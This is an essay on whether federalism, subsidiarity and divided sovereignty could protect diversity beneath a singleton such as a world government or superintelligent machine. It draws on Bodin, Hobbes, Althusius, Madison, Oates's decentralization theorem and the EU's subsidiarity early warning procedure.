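# Federalism, subsidiarity and layered sovereignty as models for diversity beneath a singleton

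## What a singleton is and why diversity beneath it needs a design

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency might be a world government or a machine far more capable than any human institution. People living under it would depend on its restraint to preserve any diversity in how they trade and govern themselves, and in their languages and beliefs.

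Political thinkers have long asked how a strong central government can leave the levels below it to run their own affairs, which is a smaller version of this problem. Federalism divides final authority between a center and the units beneath it. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Layered sovereignty is a looser term for arrangements in which several levels each hold some authority over the same people. These ideas developed in a world of many states, where a center usually had foreign rivals and subjects who could resist it. A singleton would have no rivals and perhaps no subjects able to resist.

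### Bostrom's definition

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Singletons can take very different forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could thwart its plans. Even a moral code could qualify if it told its followers to favor one another and they could monitor who complied. Once enough people followed it, the holdouts would do better by joining, and a code detailed enough to coordinate all of world society would then be a singleton without a ruler. A world government would not be a singleton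 if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races or a wasteful rush to colonize space. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

A singleton does not require uniformity. Bostrom (1998) wrote in a mailing list message that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind". The later paper compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, full of independent agents with their own goals. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, since it could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone.

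It is less clear how few those conditions could be. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that a singleton need not forbid novelty and experiment, because it could still step in later if some development turned malignant. That freedom is therefore revocable. The paper also holds that a stable singleton must regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. That would presumably mean tax rules favoring some kinds of agent over others, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. These measures go well beyond keeping the peace, and how much freedom they leave everyone else depends on what the center decides is a threat.

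Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that they concentrate risk: "All the eggs are in one basket." If a singleton turns bad, its whole civilization does too, because there are no neighboring states to carry on as before, or to overtake or reform it. The bad regime might also be permanent. The LessWrong entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might destroy one on coming to power.

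He suggests, as a hedge, that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regions within itself. This seems like sound insurance against honest error. If the center adopts a ruinous economic theory, a region that never adopted it can show how to recover. The hedge does much less against a center that has stopped caring about its subjects, because such a center has no reason to keep maintaining the variety. A design for diversity therefore can't rely on the founders' good intentions and has to keep working if the center's intentions change.

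### Markets, governments and cultures

"Diversity" covers at least three things here. Markets are diverse when people and firms decide for themselves what to make, buy and sell. Governments are diverse when communities write their own laws and choose their own officials. Cultures are diverse when different languages, religions and customs persist. A center can damage one of these by protecting another.

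Suppose a self-governing religious community bans trade with outsiders. If the center upholds the ban, it protects the community's government and probably its culture, but closes a market to members who want to trade. If the center strikes down the ban, those members gain, but the community loses its say over something it considers central to its way of life.

Another example is a small language inside a large free market. The center guarantees that goods and workers can move anywhere. Employers hire people who speak the language of most customers, so parents reasonably raise their children in that language. After a few generations the small language has no native speakers, though nobody has broken a rule. A regional government could have slowed this by requiring the small language in schools and shops, but only by restricting the market.

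Self-government can also harm minority cultures. A province that fully controls its schools may use them against a minority within its borders, and a center that respects the province's autonomy will let it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes a solution that Karl Renner and Otto Bauer explored early in the twentieth century, which was to give a scattered minority authority over its own cultural affairs wherever its members live, without giving it a territory.

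*Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) discusses a reading of Immanuel Kant, by B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, on which a single world state "tends to eliminate cultural diversity". Fang objects that this reading assumes a state needs a shared culture to hold together, which Kant would not have accepted. The assumption also looks false of real states, since India and Switzerland each contain several large language groups. Cultures can survive under one government, but whether they do depends on what that government does and what it lets others do.

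### Forms of layered government

Forms of layered government differ mainly in who has the final say on a matter and whether the center can take that authority back.

In a unitary state, one central body holds all final authority. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, gives France and Israel as examples. A unitary state can still delegate through devolution, in which the central legislature creates a lower government and gives it powers by statute, as the British Parliament did for Scotland in 1998. The central legislature can typically revoke that authority at will, even if the lower government is busy and popular.

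A federation gives two levels of government authority over the same land and people, and each level makes the final decision on some matters. Da Silva's examples are the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany. A constitution normally sets this division of powers, and neither level can change it alone. Both levels also act directly on citizens, so a resident of Texas votes for and obeys both the state government in Austin and the federal government in Washington.

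A confederation has a weaker center. Typically its members may leave and can veto many decisions, and the center has only the authority they delegate to it. Its decisions bind member governments, not citizens directly, and it often has no taxes or voters of its own. The American states from 1776 to 1787 are the standard example. Their Articles of Confederation set up a center too weak to enforce law, organize defense or secure trade between the states, and the Constitution that took effect in 1789 replaced it with a federation. The European Union is a hybrid that many scholars would class as a confederation, although it has several federal features.

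An international organization is looser still. States create it by treaty for particular purposes and keep their sovereignty. The United Nations, the largest, mostly makes recommendations, though its Security Council can make decisions that bind member states.

How a federation began also affects how much power its center has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independent states that come together, as the American states and the Swiss cantons did, usually arrange their union to constrain the center. When a unitary state gives up some authority to hold itself together, as in India, Belgium and Spain, the center tends to keep broad freedom of action. A singleton that grew out of a treaty among equals might have a similarly constrained center, while one that grew out of a sudden technological lead would be granting autonomy from above to people with little bargaining power.

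Bostrom's definition fits some of these forms better than others. A confederation whose members can leave and arm themselves contains potential rivals, so it could hardly be a singleton, though he allows that a stable alliance of leading powers might be one. A world republic could adopt a federal constitution, but an agency with effective control over taxation and territory could cut off any unit's revenue or redraw its borders, whatever the constitution said. In practice, the units' autonomy might be less secure than that of Texas and closer to Scotland's.

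The usual way to limit a center is to list its powers in a constitution or treaty. The center has these enumerated powers and no others. Powers left off the list are called residual powers. In the United States they belong to the states or the people, while Canada's constitution of 1867 did roughly the reverse and left them to the federal government. European Union lawyers call their version of the rule conferral, meaning that the Union has only the powers its member states have given it.

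*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the same device to a machine. It describes a "bounded superintelligent authority" with a constitutional mandate over one specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that states comply with treaties. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not delegated and periodically decide whether to renew the arrangement. According to the paper, the framework is moot unless someone has solved the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend) for systems that capable.

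### Why a limit on the center might hold

A written list of powers works only if people keep to it. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why powerful people ever obey constitutional rules that stand in their way. The doubt goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who reasoned that a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound."

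One reason a limit may hold is that the center accepts it. The medieval poet Dante thought a universal monarch would leave lesser kings in peace because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, such a monarch would already possess everything and so desire nothing more. A less hopeful account relies on conscience. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz (2011) replies to Levinson that people keep constitutional limits partly because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good. That is surely part of the explanation in working democracies, but this kind of commitment is also the most exposed to temptation. This is why Levinson and many before him bring up Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he did not trust himself to resist the Sirens.

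A limit may also hold because someone can enforce it. Levinson points out that naming a court as the enforcer is not a full explanation, because judges have no troops and one still has to explain why those who do have them obey. James Madison's answer, in *Federalist No. 46*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, was that the states could resist the federal government by force. He reckoned that a country can keep at most about one person in a hundred in a standing army, which gave the federal government 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could raise a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, organized by the state governments, which would outnumber the federal soldiers by more than sixteen to one.

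A limit may also hold because the center would lose something it wants by breaking it. Levinson describes several ways this can happen. A government that will need lenders or allies in the future has a reputation to protect. Rival parties that expect to take turns in office may each respect rules that will protect them when they are out. People who dislike a settled arrangement may still leave it alone if replacing it would mean a long fight over what comes next. Kant saw this kind of restraint in relations between states, writing that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". Fang reads him as arguing that a ruler with rivals needs wealth, which depends on commerce, which in turn depends on some freedom at home. A world state has no rivals, so it would lack this reason to allow freedom.

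Of these reasons, armed enforcement is no longer possible when nobody below can resist, because Bostrom's first power excludes it. Acceptance can remain, but those below could not restore it if it lapsed.

How hard it is for a singleton to impose its will may depend on whether it relies on people to enforce its orders. David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a Roman emperor who drove his subjects like beasts had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A world republic or dictatorship staffed by people would also have to persuade those who carried out its orders. Its police could refuse, and its officials would have their own stake in settled rules. A machine that did its own policing would not need the cooperation of human guards.

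*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one intermediate stage, in which AI systems have taken over much of a state's work in administration, security and justice. The state then depends less on its citizens' cooperation and can better predict and preempt their resistance. If they also contribute less in taxes, it loses less by reducing their power.

People who cannot overthrow a center may still be able to make trouble for it. Before discussing armed resistance, Madison listed milder means of opposition, including popular unrest, refusal to cooperate with federal officers, and obstruction by state legislatures. Bostrom's definition rules out threats to the center's supremacy, but a strike or a tax boycott need not threaten it. Such resistance works only as long as the center wants something from the people resisting.

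## Whether supreme authority can be divided

A charter that leaves some matters to the units assumes that two bodies can each have the final say over the same people. The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that this is impossible. If they were right, a federal constitution beneath a singleton would be only a delegation that the center could withdraw, regardless of the text.

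Civil war shaped both Bodin's and Hobbes's arguments against dividing sovereignty. Bodin lived through the wars between French Catholics and Protestants and believed that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could restore peace, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*. Hobbes thought the English Civil War would never have happened without the widespread opinion that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power.

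### The argument for one supreme authority

Bodin defined sovereignty as the "absolute and perpetual power" of a commonwealth. The case that he and Hobbes made against dividing it rests on three premises:

1. Authorities that make rules for the same people will sometimes make rules that conflict.
2. A conflict between authorities needs a final decision, because without one the parties will fight.
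3. Whoever makes the final decision is supreme over the others.

It follows that two authorities cannot both be supreme.

In *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth* (Book II, chapter 1), Bodin imagined a state with three powerful bodies to show how divided authority leads to conflict. The people choose officials, control spending and grant pardons. The nobles make laws, levy taxes and decide on war. A supreme magistrate receives everyone's oath of homage and hears final appeals. The nobles could forbid anyone to swear homage without their consent, and the magistrate could forbid anyone to obey the nobles. Only "an appeal to arms" would settle who was in charge. Bodin's real example was Denmark, which he said had not had a secure peace since its king had to share power with the nobility.

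Hobbes explained why a conflict needs a judge. If subjects accuse their ruler of breaking the terms on which he took power, and the ruler denies it, nobody has the authority to decide between them, and the dispute "returns therefore to the sword again". He thought that splitting up the powers of government would not help, because the essential ones are useless apart. A ruler who gives up the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will enforce their judgments. If he keeps the army but gives up taxation, he cannot pay the soldiers.

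Hobbes argues by regress that the final judge must be supreme. If a constitution puts the law above the ruler, there must be a judge with the power to punish him, and that judge is the new sovereign. Limiting that judge would take another judge, and so on without end, unless the chain stops at somebody whom nobody limits. In Sparta the kings led the armies, but Hobbes placed sovereignty in the ephors, the magistrates who could limit them.

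Both writers thought a single sovereign could rule a diverse people. Bodin allowed that the citizens of one commonwealth might differ in laws, language, customs and religion. Hobbes held that subjects are free to do whatever the sovereign's laws don't regulate, and his examples were buying and selling, choosing a home and a trade, and raising children. This is close to Bostrom's picture of a singleton that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves people alone.

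Such liberty, however, depends on permission. Bodin wrote that a sovereign always keeps some right over whatever he delegates. Many French lords and bishops had the right to mint coins until Francis I cancelled all these rights in one edict.

### Three meanings of supremacy

Bodin's example makes conflict look more likely than it has to be. His lawmakers can "command or forbid" anything, so they can override the other two bodies. A constitution with enumerated powers gives nobody such a power. If the center legislates on defense and the units legislate on marriage, their laws will rarely conflict, but sometimes they will. For example, a unit might exempt newly married men from military service, and the center might object that this weakens its army.

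Some disputes of this kind end without a final decision because one side gives way or the two strike a bargain. Others need a judge, but not necessarily the same one, just as every match in a football league needs a referee but different matches can have different referees. The units could have the last word on marriage, for example, and the center on defense.

If one government controls marriage and another controls defense, a follower of Hobbes can reasonably argue that whoever decides which of them may exempt newlyweds from military service is the real sovereign. In most federations a court decides such questions, though lower courts and governments sometimes dispute its right to the last word. But that court may have no power to run a school, raise a tax or take up a case that nobody has brought. It seems strange to call it the supreme authority in the country because "supreme" can mean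 at least three things.

A body is supreme in law on a matter if no other body can legally overrule it on that matter. It is supreme in force if it can compel everyone else and nobody can compel it. It is supreme in breadth if its authority covers more subjects than anyone else's.

Hobbes conflated final judgment with military command. He wrote that command of the militia makes its holder sovereign "without other institution". By that test, a court with no soldiers is not sovereign, even if its rulings are final. The premise that the final judge is supreme therefore holds only when the judge also commands the soldiers or can rely on those who do.

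The founders of a federation can divide legal supremacy by subject, giving each level as many or as few subjects as they like. They can't divide supremacy in the use of force this way, because if two armies in one country deter each other, neither is supreme. Bostrom's definition of a singleton places that supremacy at the top level, along with control of taxation and territory. A charter could still deny the center any legal authority over schools, for example, and leave the units in charge of most subjects people care about day to day.

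### The people as the owner of sovereignty

The German jurist Johannes Althusius agreed with Bodin that sovereignty is indivisible but disagreed about who holds it. In the *Preface to the First Edition* (1603) of his *Politica*, he said he held "the exact opposite" of Bodin's view that sovereign rights belong to the prince. He argued that the people own these rights and the prince only administers them, and that the people could not give them away even if they wanted to, any more than a man can transfer his life to someone else.

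He used "the people" to mean an association of associations. In the chapter *Political Sovereignty, and Ecclesiastical Communication*, he argued that families, cities and provinces existed before realms and created them. He held that a realm's members are its cities and provinces, which he compared to a ship's prow, stern and keel, while individuals are more like the boards and nails. In his view, the provinces may keep special laws and many officials may share the work of governing, but the power itself remains undivided and belongs to all the members jointly.

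This ends the regress at a different point. The members together limit the king, and no other human authority limits them. Hobbes thought the members could not really limit the king, because a people can act as one person only through its sovereign. Without a sovereign, he thought, they are just a crowd, which cannot own or enforce anything.

Althusius could point to the Dutch provinces, which had taken the exercise of sovereign rights away from the king of Spain and declared that those rights belonged to the people. The provinces were organized bodies with their own assemblies and soldiers. He set out how a realm should resist a tyrant in *Tyranny and Its Remedies*, a chapter he added after the first edition. The leading magistrates of the realm, whom he also called ephors, should first admonish the tyrant repeatedly. If that fails, they may raise an army and depose him. One part of the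 realm may also secede when its welfare clearly requires it, and defend its new status by force against the rest.

For Althusius, the people's ownership of supreme authority has practical force when the commonwealth's member units can organize and fight. He also preferred a commonwealth of medium size, partly because fear of powerful neighbors makes it cautious. A singleton has no neighbors to fear, and its units could not win a war against it.

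Althusius's layered constitution did not promise much cultural diversity either. He wanted the realm to establish true religion everywhere and expel those alien to it, with some patience for lesser errors. Bodin, who defended undivided power, believed that different religions could coexist in one commonwealth. Whether power is divided is a separate question from whether its holders are tolerant, so a minority might reasonably prefer a tolerant monarch to an intolerant province.

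James Madison put the people above both levels of a federation. *Federalist No. 39*, his 1788 essay on whether the proposed American constitution was national or federal, worked through five tests:

- The people of each state would ratify the constitution separately, which was federal.
- Voters would elect the House of Representatives and state legislatures would choose the Senate, which was a mixture.
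- The center's laws would act directly on individuals, which was national.
- Its powers would reach only certain listed subjects, which was federal.
- Amendments would need more than a national majority and less than the consent of every state, which was again a mixture.

Madison concluded that the American system was neither wholly national nor wholly federal. In *Federalist No. 46* he described the two levels of government as different agents and trustees of the people. On this view, neither level is sovereign in Bodin's sense, but each can have the final legal say on its own subjects because the people gave it that authority.

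Placing sovereignty in the people leaves open whether they are one national people or the separate peoples of the states. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who defended slavery and his state's claim to void federal laws, took the second view in *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States* (1851). He accepted that a people may divide the powers of government between two sets of agents, but held that sovereignty itself was "an entire thing" that division would destroy. Since each state had ratified the Constitution separately, he placed sovereignty wholly in the people of each state. He concluded that a state could judge for itself whether the federal government had exceeded its powers, and could secede if it saw no other remedy.

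Calhoun's distinction between sovereignty and its powers is sound, and Althusius had drawn a similar one. Calhoun's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the amendment rule, under which three quarters of the states can change the constitution for all of them. He could reply that each state had consented to the rule and could withdraw its consent. The Civil War settled the matter in practice by showing that the Union could hold the states by force, which fits Bodin's prediction about how such disputes end. But that victory is weak evidence about what the constitution had meant in 1788.

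### Leaving the last question open

Bodin classified each federation as either a single state or several. He counted the Swiss cantons as separate sovereign republics, despite their common assemblies and treasury, because no body could make law for all their subjects.

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued in *The Constitution of the German Empire* (1667) that the Holy Roman Empire fit no standard form of government. It had an emperor above hundreds of princes, bishops and free cities, known collectively as its estates. Because it was no longer even a limited monarchy but not yet a federation of states, Pufendorf called it "an irregular body resembling a monster".

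The Holy Roman Empire lasted until 1806, which counts against the view that supreme authority cannot be divided. But Pufendorf described the kind of disorder in it that Bodin warned about. The emperor kept trying to restore his old powers, while the estates pressed for complete liberty. A dispute between estates might take a century to get through the imperial court, so they usually asserted their rights by force. They could also make alliances with foreign powers, even against one another. Pufendorf estimated that Germany could raise 200,000 soldiers by taking five men from each city and one or two from each smaller town, yet the Empire had no common army or treasury.

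Pufendorf thought a league of states could be stable if its members had similar governments and nearly equal power, and if all of them gained from a union they had planned with care. But similar governments would mean giving up some of the diversity the league was supposed to protect. The members also could not have nearly equal power under a singleton, and Pufendorf observed that the leader of a league often grows strong enough to treat its weaker allies as subjects, as Rome did with the Latins.

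Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later supported the Nazi regime, argued in *Constitutional Theory* (1928) that a true federation survives by leaving open whether the center or its members are sovereign. It can do so as long as the members are alike enough that no conflict threatens the existence of either side. Once such a conflict forces an answer, the federation becomes a single state or breaks into several. This account fits the United States before 1861 rather well. It also suggests that deep differences, such as those over slavery or religion, make it dangerous to leave the question open.

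The question of who holds supreme authority can stay open only if neither side is sure it would win by forcing an answer. A singleton is sure of winning by definition. It might still choose never to force the question, out of principle or because a quarrel would harm it, but the units' uncertainty would no longer matter to it.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge was more hopeful about living without a final authority. In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), he proposed spreading sovereignty vertically, so that people would govern themselves through neighborhoods, towns, provinces, states, regions and the world as a whole, with no level dominant. He defined a body as sovereign over people when it has some authority over them that nobody supervises or can revoke. Several bodies can therefore be sovereign over the same person on different subjects. Pogge pointed out that constitutional democracies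 with separated powers have long worked without naming one arbiter for every possible dispute.

That record is good evidence against the claim that a state with no absolute sovereign must collapse into war, but it comes from countries where officials, soldiers and voters could each refuse to cooperate with a branch of government that went too far. Pogge's definition also requires authority to be irrevocable. A charter beneath a singleton can make a unit's authority irrevocable in law, but the center will still be able to revoke it in fact.

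### A charter beneath a singleton

Suppose a singleton controls all armed force, and its charter leaves language, schools and family law to the units. One province teaches children in a small language and has its own rules on marriage and inheritance. No central body has the legal authority to change any of this. The province is then sovereign in law over three subjects, but it has no supremacy in force. Its authority might still be broader than the center's, in that it handles more of its residents' affairs.

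Now the center decides that the province's schools are teaching children to reject its rule. Hobbes thought a ruler could safely give up control of the coinage or of orphaned heirs' estates, because he could still protect his subjects without it. But he thought a ruler must always keep control of doctrine, including the appointment of teachers, because people act on their opinions and bad doctrine leads to rebellion. On his view, the charter could leave parts of family law to the province, but not the schools.

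A defender of Bodin would say that the province holds a generous commission from the center, and that the center is sovereign because nobody on earth could overrule it if it took over the schools. The defender need not approve of the takeover. Bodin distinguished a sovereign's laws, which he may change, from his covenants with his subjects, which bind him as they would bind a private person. If the charter is a covenant, a center that breaks it without just cause does wrong but remains sovereign. Hobbes would deny that the center had wronged the province at all, because he thought a sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects that he could break.

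A defender of Madison would answer that the center never had authority over the schools and so could not have lent it. On this view, the people gave each level of government its own areas of authority, and a center that seizes another level's area is a usurper whose orders nobody has a duty to obey. Human officials might then refuse to help the center, but Madison also relied on the state militias, and the province has nothing like them.

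The two defenders could agree on every fact about the province and still disagree about the word "sovereign", since one uses it to mean force and the other law. The argument for indivisibility therefore fails against dividing authority by subject, which federations do routinely, but it is much stronger against dividing the power to end that division. The center of a singleton has that power, whereas neither side could count on having it in federations and leagues where both had force of their own.

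The remaining possibility is to share that power inside the top agency. Bostrom's single agency could be an assembly in which the units vote, with a rule that the charter can't be changed without their consent. Hobbes accepted that an assembly could be sovereign, and the realm Althusius described resembles one. For the rule to hold, the armed forces would have to obey the assembly only when it followed the rule, and their commander might not want to. Hobbes also warned that an assembly, unlike a monarch, can disagree with itself badly enough to start a civil war. If its members could fight one, the world would no longer have a singleton.

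## Subsidiarity: deciding which level should do a task

Subsidiarity is a rule for deciding which subjects go to which level when founders divide authority by subject. Da Silva and Weinstock's *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* describes it as a presumption that the final decision belongs to the body closest to the people it affects, usually on the condition that this body can handle the problem. Evidence can overturn a presumption, so how much the rule protects the units depends on what counts as enough evidence.

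### From a papal letter to the Treaty on European Union

Subsidiarity comes from Catholic social teaching. In *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), a letter on the economic order, Pope Pius XI complained that individualism had wrecked the associations that once stood between the individual and the state. He wrote that the state had taken over their work and was struggling under "almost infinite tasks and duties".

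Pius gave two reasons for handing the work back. In paragraph 79 he called it an injustice for a larger association to take over what a smaller one can do, because the larger one should help its members and never "destroy and absorb them". In paragraph 80 he argued, more practically, that a state does better at the things only it can do when it leaves lesser matters to subordinate groups, because it does not scatter its efforts. This second argument assumes that the center has limited attention, so it applies well to a ministry with a few thousand officials but poorly to a machine that could run a separate copy of itself for every task.

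Pius was thinking mainly of guilds and other associations within one country, and he never used the noun. Philosophy Now's *Subsidiarity* (1993) traces it to a German translation of the letter from the same year. The governments that negotiated the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 applied the idea to relations between the European Community and its member states, and it now stands in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Outside the fields where only the Union may legislate, the Union may act only if two conditions hold:

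- The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally.
- The Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action.

A center that is better at everything always meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because a province with adequate schools would keep them even if the center's were superb. But people's idea of "adequate" tends to rise with what they know is possible. A provincial hospital where one in ten patients with some disease dies seems adequate until the center finds a cure.

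### Two grounds for the presumption

The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal, in *Survey Article* (1998), held that whether a task should move to a higher level depends on whether that level would do it more efficiently or effectively. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* draws on his work to distinguish two reasons for subsidiarity. One is efficient allocation, which places each task at the lowest level that can do it effectively. The other is the value of self-government, which gives communities a claim to decide matters that mainly affect them, even when someone else would decide more efficiently.

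The two grounds usually favor giving a task to the same level, because people who live in a place tend to know what it needs. When a distant authority knows just as much, the two grounds lead to different choices.

### Oates's theorem

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates gave a precise version of the efficiency argument. His decentralization theorem applies to a public service whose benefits stay within one region and which costs the same whether the region or the center provides it. Under those conditions, letting each region provide the level that is best for it is always at least as efficient as having the center provide one uniform level everywhere.

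Suppose two regions want different levels of a service, 2 and 8 on some scale, and each region's loss is the square of the distance between the level it wants and the level it gets. If each region provides its own service, neither loses anything. A center that has to pick a single level does best at 5, where each region is 3 away from what it wants and loses 9, for a total of 18. Any other uniform level is worse. At 4, for example, the losses are 4 and 16, for a total of 20.

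Under Oates's assumptions, centralizing saves nothing, so the regions should keep the service. In practice it may save something, since one large agency can be cheaper than two small ones, or can deal with pollution that drifts across the border. Centralizing is then worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the total loss of 18. That loss is half the square of the gap between what the two regions want, so it rises quickly as they disagree more. If they wanted 4 and 6, the saving would have to exceed 2. If they wanted 2 and 20, it would have to exceed 162.

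### How a very capable center passes the test

A very capable center could pass by saving more than 18 in every field. Lower costs alone might not be enough, because a center cannot save more than the regions now spend. If they spend 15 between them, even a free service would save only 15. But a center that also cured more patients or taught children better would add gains that are not limited by current spending.

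The other way weakens the case for local control more. If the center can supply 2 to one region and 8 to the other, the loss from uniformity disappears, and any saving justifies centralizing.

In a 1999 essay on fiscal federalism, Oates allowed that a benevolent planner with perfect information could prescribe the right level of public services for each place, which would make a federal arrangement unnecessary. He thought real central governments fell short for two reasons. Local officials know more about their area's preferences and costs, and political pressure makes it hard for a central government to give some places more than others.

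Both are facts about governments run by people. A machine that could question everyone at length would have much of the missing information, and a singleton would not need votes from a region that resented its neighbor's better service. Some of the information problem would remain, because people might exaggerate what they want in order to get more. But this is a weak reason for local government, and it becomes weaker as the center gets better at predicting people.

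### The value of self-government

The remaining reason to let a lower level decide is the value of self-government. If the center predicts that a town would vote for a service level of 2 and supplies it, the townspeople get what they want without having decided anything.

The best argument for caring about the difference is that in politics, people often arrive at numbers like the 2 and the 8 in Oates's example by arguing, hearing objections and settling for a compromise. If nobody in the town has to decide, there may be no definite preference for the center to predict, however good its instruments. People who make a law can also regard it as their own, including its mistakes, and can change it when they change their minds.

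Self-government is also a skill, learned through practice. Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), wrote that town institutions are to liberty what primary schools are to learning. After a few decades of excellent central administration, a town might have nobody left who knew how to run a water supply or a school board. It would then fail the condition that a lower unit must be capable of the task, and central control would seem justified by an inability it had caused.

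This ground gives no figure for the value of self-government to compare with the center's savings. Most people would presumably give up their town's control of disease prevention if that saved thousands of lives, but not its control of festivals and school languages for slightly lower taxes. Between those cases, reasonable people will disagree about how much efficiency to give up for self-government.

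A more serious objection is that self-government can shelter local oppression. In the American South, state governments ran segregated schools and kept most Black citizens from voting, and their defenders appealed to states' rights. It took federal courts, Congress and a mass protest movement to break that system in the 1950s and 1960s. Føllesdal's later book *Subsidiarity* notes that critics raise a similar objection in international law, that the principle protects even wicked regimes from interference.

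A defender can answer that subsidiarity is only a "rebuttable presumption for the local", and that the persecution of a minority rebuts it. The minority might also invoke subsidiarity to seek control of its own schools from the province. But the same argument can be made for giving control to families, which can also be oppressive. Føllesdal and Muñiz-Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in the EU*, count human rights among the problems that appeals to subsidiarity do not fully resolve.

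The usual solution is to have the center guarantee a minimum set of rights. Such a guarantee is hard to do without, but it gives the center a reason to look into schools, marriage and religion, where local variety matters most. An essay in E-International Relations describes a "positive" form of subsidiarity, under which the higher level has a duty to intervene when lower units cannot achieve certain ends. A very capable center could find grounds to intervene almost anywhere under such a duty.

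### The early warning system

The European Union has the most developed procedure for enforcing subsidiarity. Protocol No 2 to its treaties gives national parliaments an early warning system, in force since 2009, which works as follows:

1. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sends each proposal to the national parliaments. For example, the European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2)* (2025), a letter of 4 September, opened the procedure for a proposal dated 16 July.
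2. Each parliament, or either chamber of one, has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the proposal breaches subsidiarity.
3. Every parliament has two votes. Where it has two chambers, each chamber has one. The 27 member states therefore have 54 votes.
4. If the objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18, the parliaments have shown a "yellow card". For proposals on police cooperation or criminal justice, a quarter is enough, currently 14. The Commission must review the proposal, but it can keep, change or withdraw it as long as it gives reasons.
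5. If a majority objects to a proposal under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, they have shown an "orange card". Should the Commission keep the proposal, 55 percent of the member governments or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds.

The parliaments can therefore use a yellow card to require a review of a proposal and an explanation, but not to veto it. By the end of 2025 they had issued three yellow cards and no orange cards.

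The first yellow card came in 2012, against Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike where companies provide services across borders. Twelve chambers with 19 votes objected. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity but withdrew it, saying it was unlikely to win enough political support. The law needed every government's consent, so it might well have failed even without the yellow card.

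In 2013 national parliaments objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office, which would prosecute fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept its proposal. The governments could not agree unanimously, so in 2017 twenty of them created the office under a procedure that binds only the states taking part. The unanimity rule and the option to stay out protected the objectors better than the yellow card had.

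The third case, in 2016, concerned the pay of posted workers, whose employer in one member state sends them to work temporarily in another. The Commission wanted them to receive the same pay as local workers. Chambers from eleven countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, objected. Lower wages in that region gave firms an advantage in bidding for work abroad. The Commission replied that posting is inherently cross-border and kept the proposal, which became law in 2018. The dispute was more about whether the rule was a good one than about which level should set it.

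Parliaments now use the procedure much less. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) shows reasoned opinions falling from 84 in 2013 to none in 2019, then rising to 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. IPEX, the parliaments' shared database, lists 18 opinions for 2025, with no more than two on any proposal. A plan to phase out Russian gas imports came closest to a yellow card, with Hungary and Slovakia casting 4 of the 18 votes needed. In 2025 parliaments also filed 377 documents under the "political dialogue", an informal channel without votes where they can comment on anything in a proposal.

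Many parliaments also depend on others for their analysis. In a 2026 survey for the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees, 24 chambers said they used the Commission's own impact assessment to check whether its proposals respect subsidiarity. Thirty-one used input from their national government, which votes on most EU laws. Only ten used academic or third-party analysis.

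At the end of 2024, COSAC recommended lowering the threshold for the yellow card. The Commission opposed the change and noted that it would require amending the treaties, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. A lower threshold would trigger more reviews, but the Commission would still decide what to do after each one.

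Once a law has passed, a government can ask the Court of Justice to annul it for breaching subsidiarity, either for itself or on behalf of its parliament. As of September 2025, the Court had never annulled an EU law on that ground. In 2024, the French National Assembly became the first parliamentary chamber to bring such a case, against a regulation on asylum and migration. The European Commission listed the case as still pending a year later.

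### Davies's objection

The legal scholar Gareth Davies (2006) offers an explanation for the Court's record in *Subsidiarity*. He found the same exchange in challenges to EU laws on working time, biotechnology, tobacco and food supplements. The challengers argued that member states could adequately protect health or safety themselves. The Court replied that the law's aim was to harmonize national rules so that their differences would not obstruct trade. The challenges failed because no state can harmonize national rules alone.

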